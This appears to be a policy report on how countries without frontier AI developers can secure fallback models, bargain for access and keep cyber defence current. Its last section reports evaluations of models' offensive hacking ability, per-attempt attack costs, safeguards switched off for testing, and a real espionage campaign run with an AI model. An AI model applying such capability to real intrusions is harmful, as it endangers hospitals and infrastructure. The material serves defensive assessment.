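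The office also needs to consider a model that stays available but produces errors. If a fault spoils 1 per cent of the letters and nobody notices for 30 days, the office sends out 6,000 wrong letters. Unlike a backlog, these are mixed in with correct letters, so staff may have to recheck all 600,000 to find them, unless the logs record which ones the faulty version produced.

### The cost of refusing

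An institution can avoid some of these risks by refusing to use foreign-built models, but it then has to do the work another way. If the same office refuses the model and its staff can answer only 14,000 letters a day, it falls behind by 6,000 a day, as it did during the outage with a fallback, but now the shortage is permanent. After 60 days the backlog is 360,000 letters, as large as the one left by an 18-day outage with no fallback, and it is still growing. The office could hire more people, but refusing the model would then cost it their salaries.

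Woodward and Rogoyski argue that companies in a country without advanced models become less productive than their foreign competitors and lose tools that help them resist attacks. They cite a 2024 IBM study in which organisations that extensively used AI and automation in security lost on average over $2 million less per data breach. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, since organisations that can afford such tools may also have better security in other ways. The study also covered many kinds of security software, so it is weak evidence about frontier models.

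An institution that refuses a foreign-built model to protect its confidential documents may still expose them. Staff who have no approved model may paste those documents into a free chatbot at home, where the institution has no contract with the provider and no record of what was shared.

An institution usually has options between using the best hosted model and using none at all. A hospital that will not send patient records abroad can run an older open-weight model on its own machines. The drawback is any loss in quality, which the hospital can measure by testing both this model and the hosted one on the same cases, with no real patients in them. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much routine security work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model.

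## What fallback can a region afford to run itself?

A country with tens of millions of dollars to spend can run a very capable open-weight model on its own machines. Training a model that rivals the best ones would cost billions, and the country would have to keep spending to keep up. For most regions, a realistic fallback is therefore a model someone else has trained.

### The cost of training and the cost of running

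Training a frontier model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of one to three billion for the models of late 2027. The developer also needs a cluster of GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation. A cluster of 100,000 costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Research staff account for a quarter to half of development costs, and a small country can't hire enough of them. Some of these figures come from consultancies' blogs and may be far from accurate, but most countries couldn't afford even half these amounts.

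Reproducing an older model is much cheaper. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. By 2026, a model that had cost tens of millions of dollars to train three years earlier could be reproduced for less than ten million. A determined state can therefore build an older model, but it can usually download one for free, so the money is better spent on computers to run it.

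### The portfolio

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries without frontier developers buy four things, for tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in all.

| Element | What the country gets | Rough cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference capacity | Computers under national control, running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign model's withdrawal |
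| Control of data | Authority over the data that AI systems use, and legal power to audit the systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Adapted national models | Open-weight models fine-tuned for local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by global developers |
| Testing and skilled staff | People who can evaluate, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what is available |

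These are the two researchers' own estimates, meant only as orders of magnitude. Staff costs are the easiest to underestimate because they recur. A testing body that costs $20 million a year costs $100 million over five years, which may be more than the computers cost. Small countries can share both the testing body and the computers. Woodward and Rogoyski point to Europe's jointly funded supercomputers as a model.

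They also observe that most of the money governments announce is for training models, although most of the economic value and nearly all the legal exposure come from running them.

### What holding the weights secures

Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the chipmaker AMD, so a ministry can keep a copy on one ordinary hard drive, out of any foreign government's reach, and make as many more copies as it likes.

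A copy of the weights is useless without the software to run it. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, could run Kimi K3 at launch only as a ready-made package with several unfinished components. A ministry should therefore store working software alongside the weights and check periodically that the two still run together.

The licence matters too. Kimi K3 comes under Moonshot's own licence instead of a standard open-source one, according to *Kimi K3*, a reference page from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. Developers have trouble enforcing such terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. But a government that intends to obey the licence still has to read it before relying on the model.

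### The hardware for a large fallback

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, which averages about three quarters of an English word. The computers running it still have to keep all the weights in fast memory, because the next token may need different ones. A large model is therefore expensive to run for one person but much cheaper per person when many share it.

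The number of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) needed to hold the model depends on their type. *Kimi K3*, the guide for another serving program, SGLang, lists eight Nvidia B300s, 16 H200s or B200s, or 32 of the older H100s. Eight recent AMD chips are also enough. The guide also covers Huawei's Ascend chips, starting at 32 cards, but on those the model cannot yet call other software, which an AI agent needs to do.

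Older chips are also slower. In a Hugging Face user's test, H200s produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single user, while vLLM reached 111 on eight of Nvidia's newer chips.

These are minimums, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators because the model runs more efficiently when many chips share a very fast connection. Sixty-four chips would cost about two to three million dollars at the per-chip price of the large clusters above, and they would draw roughly 100 kilowatts. A buyer of one small system would probably pay more per chip, and a second site in case of fire would double the cost.

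### How many people could use it

In published tests tuned for throughput, Kimi K3 handled between 2,000 and 3,000 tokens a second per chip. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2,633. The estimate below uses 2,500 tokens a second per chip, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes. Its other inputs are assumptions about an office.

1. At that speed, 64 chips handle 160,000 tokens a second.
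2. In a typical request, the model reads 8,000 tokens, or about a dozen pages, and writes 1,000. The installation can then complete 64,000 requests an hour.
3. The operator keeps half the capacity free for faults and sudden peaks, which leaves 32,000.
4. Each person sends five requests in the busiest hour, so the installation can serve 6,400 people.

If each person sends ten requests in that hour, the installation can serve only 3,200 people. Long answers would reduce that number, since writing takes more computation than reading and Kimi K3 reasons at length before it answers. Batch work is easier to fit in. If each letter took one such request, the office in the previous section that answers 20,000 letters a day would need the whole installation for only about 19 minutes a day.

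Agents need far more computing capacity. In SemiAnalysis's recordings of programming agents, a median session had 65 steps, and in a median step the model read 142,000 tokens and wrote 444. On eight B300 chips, running more than eight sessions at once did not increase total output, because the data the model keeps for each session filled the memory. LMSYS divided that data among the chips more efficiently and ran 48 sessions on eight chips of the same generation. An installation of 64 chips could therefore run between 64 and 384 agents, depending largely on the software. With 384 agents running, each would write about 11 tokens a second and take about 40 seconds to complete a median step.

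A country with a million public employees would need about 156 such installations to give everyone a fallback for ordinary office work, and the hardware alone would cost $300 million to $500 million. Covering only the 5 per cent whose work matters most would take eight installations and about $15 million to $26 million. The smaller plan is well within Woodward and Rogoyski's range, but the government has to decide in advance which employees to cover.

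Owning the machines is unlikely to save much money. If the 6,400 people each sent 20 requests a day for 250 working days, a year's use would cost about $1.2 million at Moonshot's advertised prices. The chips alone would cost $500,000 to $800,000 a year if they lasted four years, and the owner would also have to pay for electricity, a building and engineers. The owner would be paying for control. An idle installation costs almost as much as a busy one, so it makes sense to use it every day for confidential work and, in an outage, to postpone whatever can wait.

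### What four countries can run today

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, tracks national programmes in its Sovereign AI Index. Woodward and Rogoyski report from the April 2026 edition that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for more than two thirds of disclosed investment. About 70 per cent of the projects involve a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. The index concludes that a country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly ends up depending on another part of the American industry, such as chipmakers.

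| Country | What it can run | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Open-weight models on the Isambard-AI supercomputer | Nvidia chips, and access to the newest closed models |
| United Arab Emirates | Its own Falcon open-weight models | American chips and expertise, under American export conditions |
| India | Sarvam's models for Indian languages, in use in health and education | Chips and some of the capital |
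| Switzerland | Apertus, a model trained on a Swiss public supercomputer | Nvidia chips |

Britain has the hardware for a serious fallback. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and if 32 of them can hold Kimi K3, the machine could in theory run about 170 copies. But researchers already use it, so the government would need a rule about whose work stops in an emergency. The machine draws about five megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws roughly 25 to 35 times as much, so it is far too small to train models that keep up with the frontier. A group of British firms is using Isambard-AI to build a national open-weight model, which they planned to release in late 2026.

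The Emirates have reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. They also have an agreement with the United States for an enormous data-centre campus, and in return they accepted limits on their cooperation with China. They have more computing power than almost any other dependent country, but they have also made more commitments to the US government, which could cut off their supply of chips.

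India has concentrated on putting models to use. Sarvam's models serve languages that foreign developers neglect, which makes them valuable even when foreign services work normally. The country's newest supercomputer, set up in 2026, has Emirati financing and uses American chips.

Switzerland knows the most about its model. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, and published its weights, its training code and the means to rebuild its training data. Swiss engineers can therefore check what went into the model, and could train it again. The larger version has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3, so it fits on one or two modern accelerators. Apertus was never a frontier model and would be a poor substitute for one on difficult work.

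Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on the Carnegie Endowment's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (June 2026), call what the stronger programmes achieve "managed interdependence". These countries control how they use AI and have a fallback, but none makes all the parts itself.

All four rely on American-designed chips, and the United States can restrict those as well as models. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach unauthorised buyers. The rule took effect immediately, though Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as an interim final rule,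 which the department can still revise. Chips already in a Brazilian data centre will keep working, but a government there planning a fallback should order spares early.

### Will China keep publishing weights?

Chinese companies publish the best open weights, but Beijing has not settled how freely they may publish them. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both and has yet to decide on the balance. Hogue-Spears (2026) reports in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming* that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that summer to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models. Hogue-Spears sees little evidence of a halt to open-weight releases, partly because they are China's most successful way of spreading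 its AI abroad, especially in the global South.

On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Officials called this routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through an API. This is the opposite of what a dependent country needs, because Beijing could later cut off hosted services but could not take back model weights.

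Chinese developers have so far continued to release model weights. On 22 October, an account linked to China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The same account said that AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026). But a registration process lets officials delay or refuse a release, and foreign users might not find out until the expected model fails to appear.

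### Could the United States restrict their use?

By mid-October 2026 the United States had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower response that combines limits on government purchases, technical measures to stop others copying American models, and support for American open-weight developers.

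*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists stronger options for the government: an emergency economic order, supply-chain restrictions and a ban limited to critical infrastructure. MacCarthy himself proposes a milder measure, in which cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face would host foreign open models only after checking that they had passed American safety tests.

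Any of these would affect other countries mainly through American companies. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on weights that are already public work only at certain chokepoints. A site that distributes models is one, and a rented American cloud is probably another. The controls can't reach a copy on a government's own disks in Nairobi, as long as the government also owns the machines that run it.

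The US government could also press its allies to give up Chinese models, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. MacCarthy thinks this will be hard after June, when American models became unavailable overnight. If the US and China both tightened their rules at the same time, a region would still have American and European open-weight models, but these are further behind the frontier than Chinese ones.

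### How a stored model ages

A stored model stays the same while other models improve. If a region saves a model that is five months behind the frontier and can't get better weights for a year, that model will then be 17 months behind.

How much a stored model's age matters depends on the task. A model that drafts replies to taxpayers will probably do the job as well next year as it does now, provided staff supply the current tax rules with each request. Age matters much more in cyber security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one from 18 months earlier, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Defenders with an 18-month-old stored model would be looking for flaws with a far weaker tool than their attackers had.

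A region can slow the ageing of its fallback model by replacing it regularly, for as long as new open weights are released. The region should download each better open-weight model as soon as it comes out, even if it lacks the staff or computers to use it yet, because there may not be another release.

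## Should a region bargain for access, build its own frontier models or leave the race?

An open-weight fallback can keep a region's services running during an outage, but it does not give the region the newest models. Some advisers want governments to bargain with the United States and its AI companies for guaranteed access to these models. Others want several countries to build a frontier model together. A third group thinks governments should not compete to build the most powerful model.

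### The case for bargaining

A group of AI researchers, investors and think-tank staff published *Europe 2031*, a scenario of European decline, on 11 June 2026, the day before the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. In the story, Germany and France propose in 2027 to require European-only AI for critical public-sector work. Organisations that have already switched have defences well behind the frontier, and a wave of ransomware hits them hardest. In 2029 computing power runs short, the United States rations it by country, and most of Europe loses half its allocation from American cloud companies. In 2031 the United States demands control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs.

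To avoid this, *Europe 2031* proposes making Europe indispensable. Europe would host tens of gigawatts of AI computing, built with American partners and under European jurisdiction, in return for guaranteed access. It would also form a small coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, argues in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that Europe can't rely on American companies' need for its customers, because companies short of computing power would have little reason to keep serving them.

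Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes a "compute-for-access" bargain in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A country would help an AI company build a large data centre quickly, and the company would promise in writing to sell that country the same models it sells to American businesses. He thinks an offer of one gigawatt within one to two years could win such a promise.

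Speed matters more than cheap electricity when companies choose where to build data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a year sooner. Countries with expensive electricity therefore have a chance to attract data centres, but only if they can issue permits and connect sites to the grid quickly.

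Leicht prefers deals with companies because the US government can reopen its deals over unrelated disputes. In December 2025, the US brought food safety standards into talks on a technology pact with Britain. A company with contracts and a data centre abroad would have its own reason to lobby Washington against restrictions.

Leicht also wants countries to use their industries as leverage. AI may design a drug, but someone still has to test and manufacture it. His paper *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* advises countries to make themselves valuable at the bottlenecks that appear as intelligence gets cheaper, and in the interview he names Europe, Japan and South Korea as good at this.

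The guarantee would cover only models on general sale. Leicht expects that for a restricted model such as Mythos, partners would also have to meet American security standards, including limits on ties to China. He concedes that no existing deal contains such a guarantee. The United Arab Emirates struggled to get chips at all, and Norway negotiated its data centre before access became an urgent concern.

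### Does leverage survive its use?

In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues that this kind of bargain would leave Europe weaker. She is replying to another essay of Leicht's, in which America builds the models and Europe supplies the factories. A model built into a manufacturer's systems would take in its processes, trade secrets, prices and correspondence. In her view, bargaining power depends on having an alternative, and a factory that runs on one company's model and cloud no longer has one. The contract will not protect the factory when circumstances change. European firms have already had this experience with American search engines and app stores, which were supposed to offer fair terms because they needed websites and apps.

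Kaltheuner, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, calculates that the scenario's target of 15 per cent of the world's AI computing by 2031 would require about 55 gigawatts in Europe, compared with about two today. Running continuously, that capacity would use some 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than all the electricity Germany consumed in 2024. Europe would also be competing for chips with the countries it wants as coalition partners. Kaltheuner also points out that the scenario undermines its own remedy, because the rationing of 2029 is a routine American decision made under scarcity, when a guarantee would be hardest to honour.

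Leicht and Caffarra are partly talking about different assets. A manufacturer that hands over its know-how cannot take it back, so Caffarra is probably right that this leverage disappears with use. A data centre, however, continues to need electricity and permits, so the host's position can improve once a foreign company has paid for the building. Economists who study mining and oil call this the obsolescing bargain. The host's leverage is limited, though, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years and the threat to access comes from the US government, which has not invested in the building. A region that bargains should therefore offer things it can later withhold, and keep its industrial data on systems it controls.

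Even a strong asset can give a region little bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for advanced chips. The blogger guywj observes in *The Future's Not Set* that this monopoly gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and invited more American pressure, because the United States could retaliate in security, finance or trade. He suggests that countries pool what they have, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory chips and Canadian energy. Nobody has seriously tried this, and the United States could still offer one member a better deal to leave.

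*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bargaining needs a credible alternative and that middle powers should be willing to turn to China if America refuses access. Threatening to do so would strengthen their position, but countries such as Japan and Poland could hardly carry out the threat because they rely on American military protection.

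### What bargaining has achieved

The G7 summit in Evian, France, opened three days after the June order. Delegates discussed exempting "trusted partners" from the ban, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The partners could be countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Star. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the French president expected results within weeks.

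Washington lifted the controls on 30 June but did not give its allies a lasting guarantee. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, Reiners (2026) wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the summit. He considers European fears of a deliberate shutdown overblown, since Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies, but he thinks it should guarantee access anyway.

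The EU had something to bargain with in late June, when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains. France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chip technology, including ASML's machines. Reiners reports that when Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, his top request was access to American chips and models. He came home without even an informal promise, so the EU had protected its freedom to export but had not secured its own supply.

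The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, eventually received Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after its release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By late September, its successor, Mythos 5.1, was available only to a set of American organisations. Three months is most of the adaptation buffer, so ENISA had little time to use Mythos 5 before attackers had something comparable.

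The EU has also looked for partners elsewhere. On 30 October, at a summit in Montréal, Canada and the EU launched an Alliance for the Future (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future*, 2026). In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) promise to work together on "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure", as well as on data, models and software. This could in time give both sides more alternatives, and so a better bargaining position, but it cannot give either of them access to an American model.

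### Galileo and an ally's promise

Europe has worried before about relying on a technology the US could restrict. The US military runs GPS, the satellite navigation system, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. President Clinton ended the practice, but a later president could have resumed it. The EU built its own system, Galileo, despite a December 2001 letter from the Pentagon urging European defence ministers to oppose it. In 2004 the EU and the US agreed to make their signals compatible, and Galileo began providing services in December 2016.

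In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. That was a stronger commitment than Clinton's because it removed the capability. An ally's promise is also more credible when breaking it would hurt the ally, and it matters less when those relying on it have an alternative. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, most people did not notice because their phones also used GPS.

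By these standards, the existing arrangements for AI are weak. Under hosted access, Americans can still cut a region off. Leicht's data centres would make doing so more expensive for American companies. A region can prevent a cutoff only by running the weights on its own machines, and the leading American developers do not hand over the weights of their best models.

The comparison with Galileo fails in several ways, and most of them make building a frontier model look harder:

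- A navigation signal that was accurate in 2016 is still useful today, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months.
- Galileo cost upwards of €10 billion over about two decades, a small fraction of what a frontier project would need.
- Europe could make the satellites itself, but a frontier project would need American chips.
- The military can deny GPS to one area by jamming it, which affects everyone there. An AI company can refuse individual customers.

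In June, Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so the order affected both. As companies get better at checking identity, excluding only foreigners will become easier for the United States and do less harm to Americans. Galileo's success is therefore a reason to worry about access, but it is a better precedent for keeping a dependable second source, such as a stored open-weight model, than for racing to the frontier.

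### The case for building

Advocates of a joint frontier model often compare it to Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created when American companies dominated the industry. A policy brief by Joshua Tan and others calls for an international, public-private AI lab on that model (Public AI, 2025). *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that Europe and its partners could pool enough computing power to produce a frontier model within a few years, though keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who have already left for American labs and whom a joint project would need to win back.

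*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the June order, describes what a serious attempt to build frontier models would involve. It estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Estimated cost, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to win public support, such as help with electricity bills | 80 |
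| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Rented and requisitioned computers for the start | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the research | 3 |

Leicht admits that his numbers may be far off, but he believes they are the right order of magnitude. The EU, Canada and Australia, which he considers the most likely founding members, would pay about half a per cent of their combined economic output each year. They could afford that if they judged it essential for their security.

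His argument assumes that the best models bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that nobody can rely on the United States for access. If both are true, a country without its own frontier model is at the mercy of those who have one, and cheaper plans do not solve that problem.

The political obstacles may be worse than the cost. The project would have to buy its chips from American companies, and the US government could block the sales. Leicht suggests threatening to withhold chipmaking machines and materials in response, partly so that the chipmaker Nvidia would lobby for the project. This would use up the same leverage that others want to trade for access. The US government could also draw members away with better offers, and Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. If everything went well, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years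 after its launch, and it would then have to find customers.

Current European plans are much smaller. In November 2026, according to the news agency Xinhua, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. She said Europe's wider technological sovereignty would need €500 billion or more in investment. Months earlier, Leicht had cited the gigafactories as a good idea that the Commission had watered down.

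A cheaper option is a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. Leicht thinks this fails whether or not the United States withholds its best models. If it does, followers can't study or copy them, and being second gives no protection. If it doesn't, a country can buy American models. But the events of 2026 fall between these two cases. Access disappeared for 18 days in June, and some newer models reached allies late. A follower's model would be useful during such interruptions and delays, although a region can get much of the same benefit from Chinese open-weight models as long as their developers keep publishing them.

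Leicht himself concludes that governments will not build the frontier project, and that managing dependence is a reasonably hedged bet for now. guywj would first build the coalition to bargain for access. If the coalition held together but the bargaining failed, its members could go on to build a model. If it fell apart, they would have spent far less than $500 billion to find out that it could not hold.

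### The case for leaving the race

In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron argues that Europe should use AI widely but stop chasing the most powerful models. He compares a frontier model to a Ferrari, which is of little use to someone planning public transport in Paris. In his view, last year's models can still handle most office work, so Europe should compete on how well its companies and public services use AI, using open-weight models for much of the work.

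Caudron also thinks the Europe 2031 plan is self-defeating, because the more American infrastructure Europe hosts, the more it depends on companies under American jurisdiction, and those companies cannot give a binding guarantee against their own government.

Like him, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that adoption is important and that middle powers can lead in adapting AI to their governments and economies. But they mean frontier AI, so they disagree with him about whether good adoption requires the best model.

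Using an older model probably doesn't matter for drafting letters or summarising meetings. Caudron's argument is weakest on security. Attackers choose which model they use, and a defender with a much older one will miss flaws that they can find. The ransomware wave in *Europe 2031* is fiction, but tests by Britain's AISI show models improving quickly at simulated attacks. Caudron argues that no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order. Even if that is true of an all-out attack, it does not cover criminals, or lesser forms of pressure such as withholding a model from a few countries.

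Businesses may also fall behind foreign competitors. Leicht fears that a lead of several months could compound if American companies use it to speed up their research and software development. Kaltheuner replies that a better model is worth buying only if the extra value exceeds its price, and that American providers can raise the price once customers depend on them. Neither has measured how much a delay of a few months costs an economy.

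### Choosing without knowing how the market will develop

The choice depends largely on whether frontier models stay ahead of open ones. Kaltheuner points out that open models have followed closed ones by months, and that *Europe 2031* assumes this trend will break. That is not certain, but it could happen if a government banned open weights or kept the best models secret. Outsiders would then find it hard even to measure the gap.

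In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) sorts the possibilities by whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. The table's last column lists a suggested strategy for each outcome, but these suggestions are not from his essay.

| Scenario | Models | Capital needed | Europe's position | Strategy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Interchangeable | Low | Lacking frontier labs no longer matters much | Leave the race |
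| Brent Crude AI | Interchangeable | High | Application developers have an opening | Leave the race and switch between suppliers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Different leaders in different fields | Low | Strongest, thanks to its industrial base | Build specialised models |
| Big AI | A few clear leaders | High | Managing dependence | Bargain, or build together at full scale |

The companies that supply chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios, so a region that leaves the race may still depend on foreign hardware. Gahntz recommends measures that help in most of the scenarios, including rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers, public purchasing that supports alternatives, and conditions on public AI spending.

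Selective sovereignty applies similar reasoning to a whole country, which controls the few functions it could not do without and buys the rest. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues for this middle course because middle powers can't match the United States or China in every part of AI and should not cut themselves off from useful partnerships. A government could run tax, health and emergency services on models it holds itself, use the strongest foreign model for cyber defence while it can, and let private firms choose their own models.

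This is the most sensible course for most countries at present, because it does not depend on predicting the frontier correctly. It is also compatible with bargaining, since a country with a working fallback can refuse a bad deal. It is weakest in cyber defence, where the fallback is furthest from good enough. A government should therefore bargain first for early access for its security agencies, then for parity in the commercial market.

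## How can cyber defence keep up with attackers who use AI?

AI has made it much easier to find and exploit flaws in software, but patches are still slow to reach the machines that need them. Defenders can keep up by installing patches faster and by arranging their networks so that an intruder who finds one unpatched flaw can't do much with it. A country can do both without having its own frontier AI developer.

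### Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

In cyber security, AI has most changed the search for software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By autumn the effect was visible in ordinary software updates. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in one month.

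Attempts to break in have become cheap too. On AISI's simulated company network, one full-length attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro made the least progress. At these prices, an attacker can afford to fail often and to try many organisations at once.

AI can also write a patch, the code that repairs a flaw, but writing it is only part of the work. The software's maker has to check that the patch breaks nothing else. Each user then has to test it with their own systems and find a time to restart them. Suppose a repair takes 30 days, including five to write the patch. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the repair still takes 26 days.

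Finding more flaws also lengthens the queue of patches to install. A hospital that can install 120 patches a month keeps up when 100 arrive. If 200 arrive, it falls behind by 80 a month and has 480 waiting after half a year. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the most immediate problem may be that frontier models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The hospital can limit the danger by first patching the systems that outsiders can reach from the internet.

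### The July 2026 test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI ran two tests of how well the model could attack software and networks.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests a model on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to crash the program, then to read and change its memory, and finally to make it run any code. That last stage, called arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take over the target.

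The other test was the 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network. The table also includes the American models' average ExploitBench score, from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | About 76% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
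| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | None reported | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts for the best two |

A small change in a model's reliability at each step greatly changes how often it completes a whole attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each one 93 per cent of the time would complete about one attack in ten. It would need to succeed at each step 98 to 99 per cent of the time to complete six or seven in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry them, but on this arithmetic a modest improvement could take an open-weight model from occasional to regular success.

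The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. The test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the end. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The comparison overstates what the public can do with the American models, because the evaluators had switched off those models' extra safeguards to measure the most they could do.

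In March, no public model could complete the NCSC's simulated attack, Woodward and Rogoyski report. The best got a little over halfway, at about £65 an attempt. Those figures are now out of date. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, and AISI's December test put Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly level with a closed model from June. The NCSC also found in March that AI-run attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect, but defenders shouldn't count on that still being true.

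### AI in real attacks

Real attacks have so far been less novel than the test results might suggest. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, the attackers used mostly ordinary open-source tools, but they organised the work in a new way and could do more at once. Some of the model's findings were exaggerated or invented, so people had to check them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet.

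The NCSC has also found that even hackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have a patch. By early November, according to Martin, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. Horne of the NCSC nevertheless warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months, and the agency thinks it highly likely that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

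In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (summarised in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security services and stand to gain from a sense of urgency. But in June the Five Eyes agencies, which sell no such services, had also given a timescale of months.

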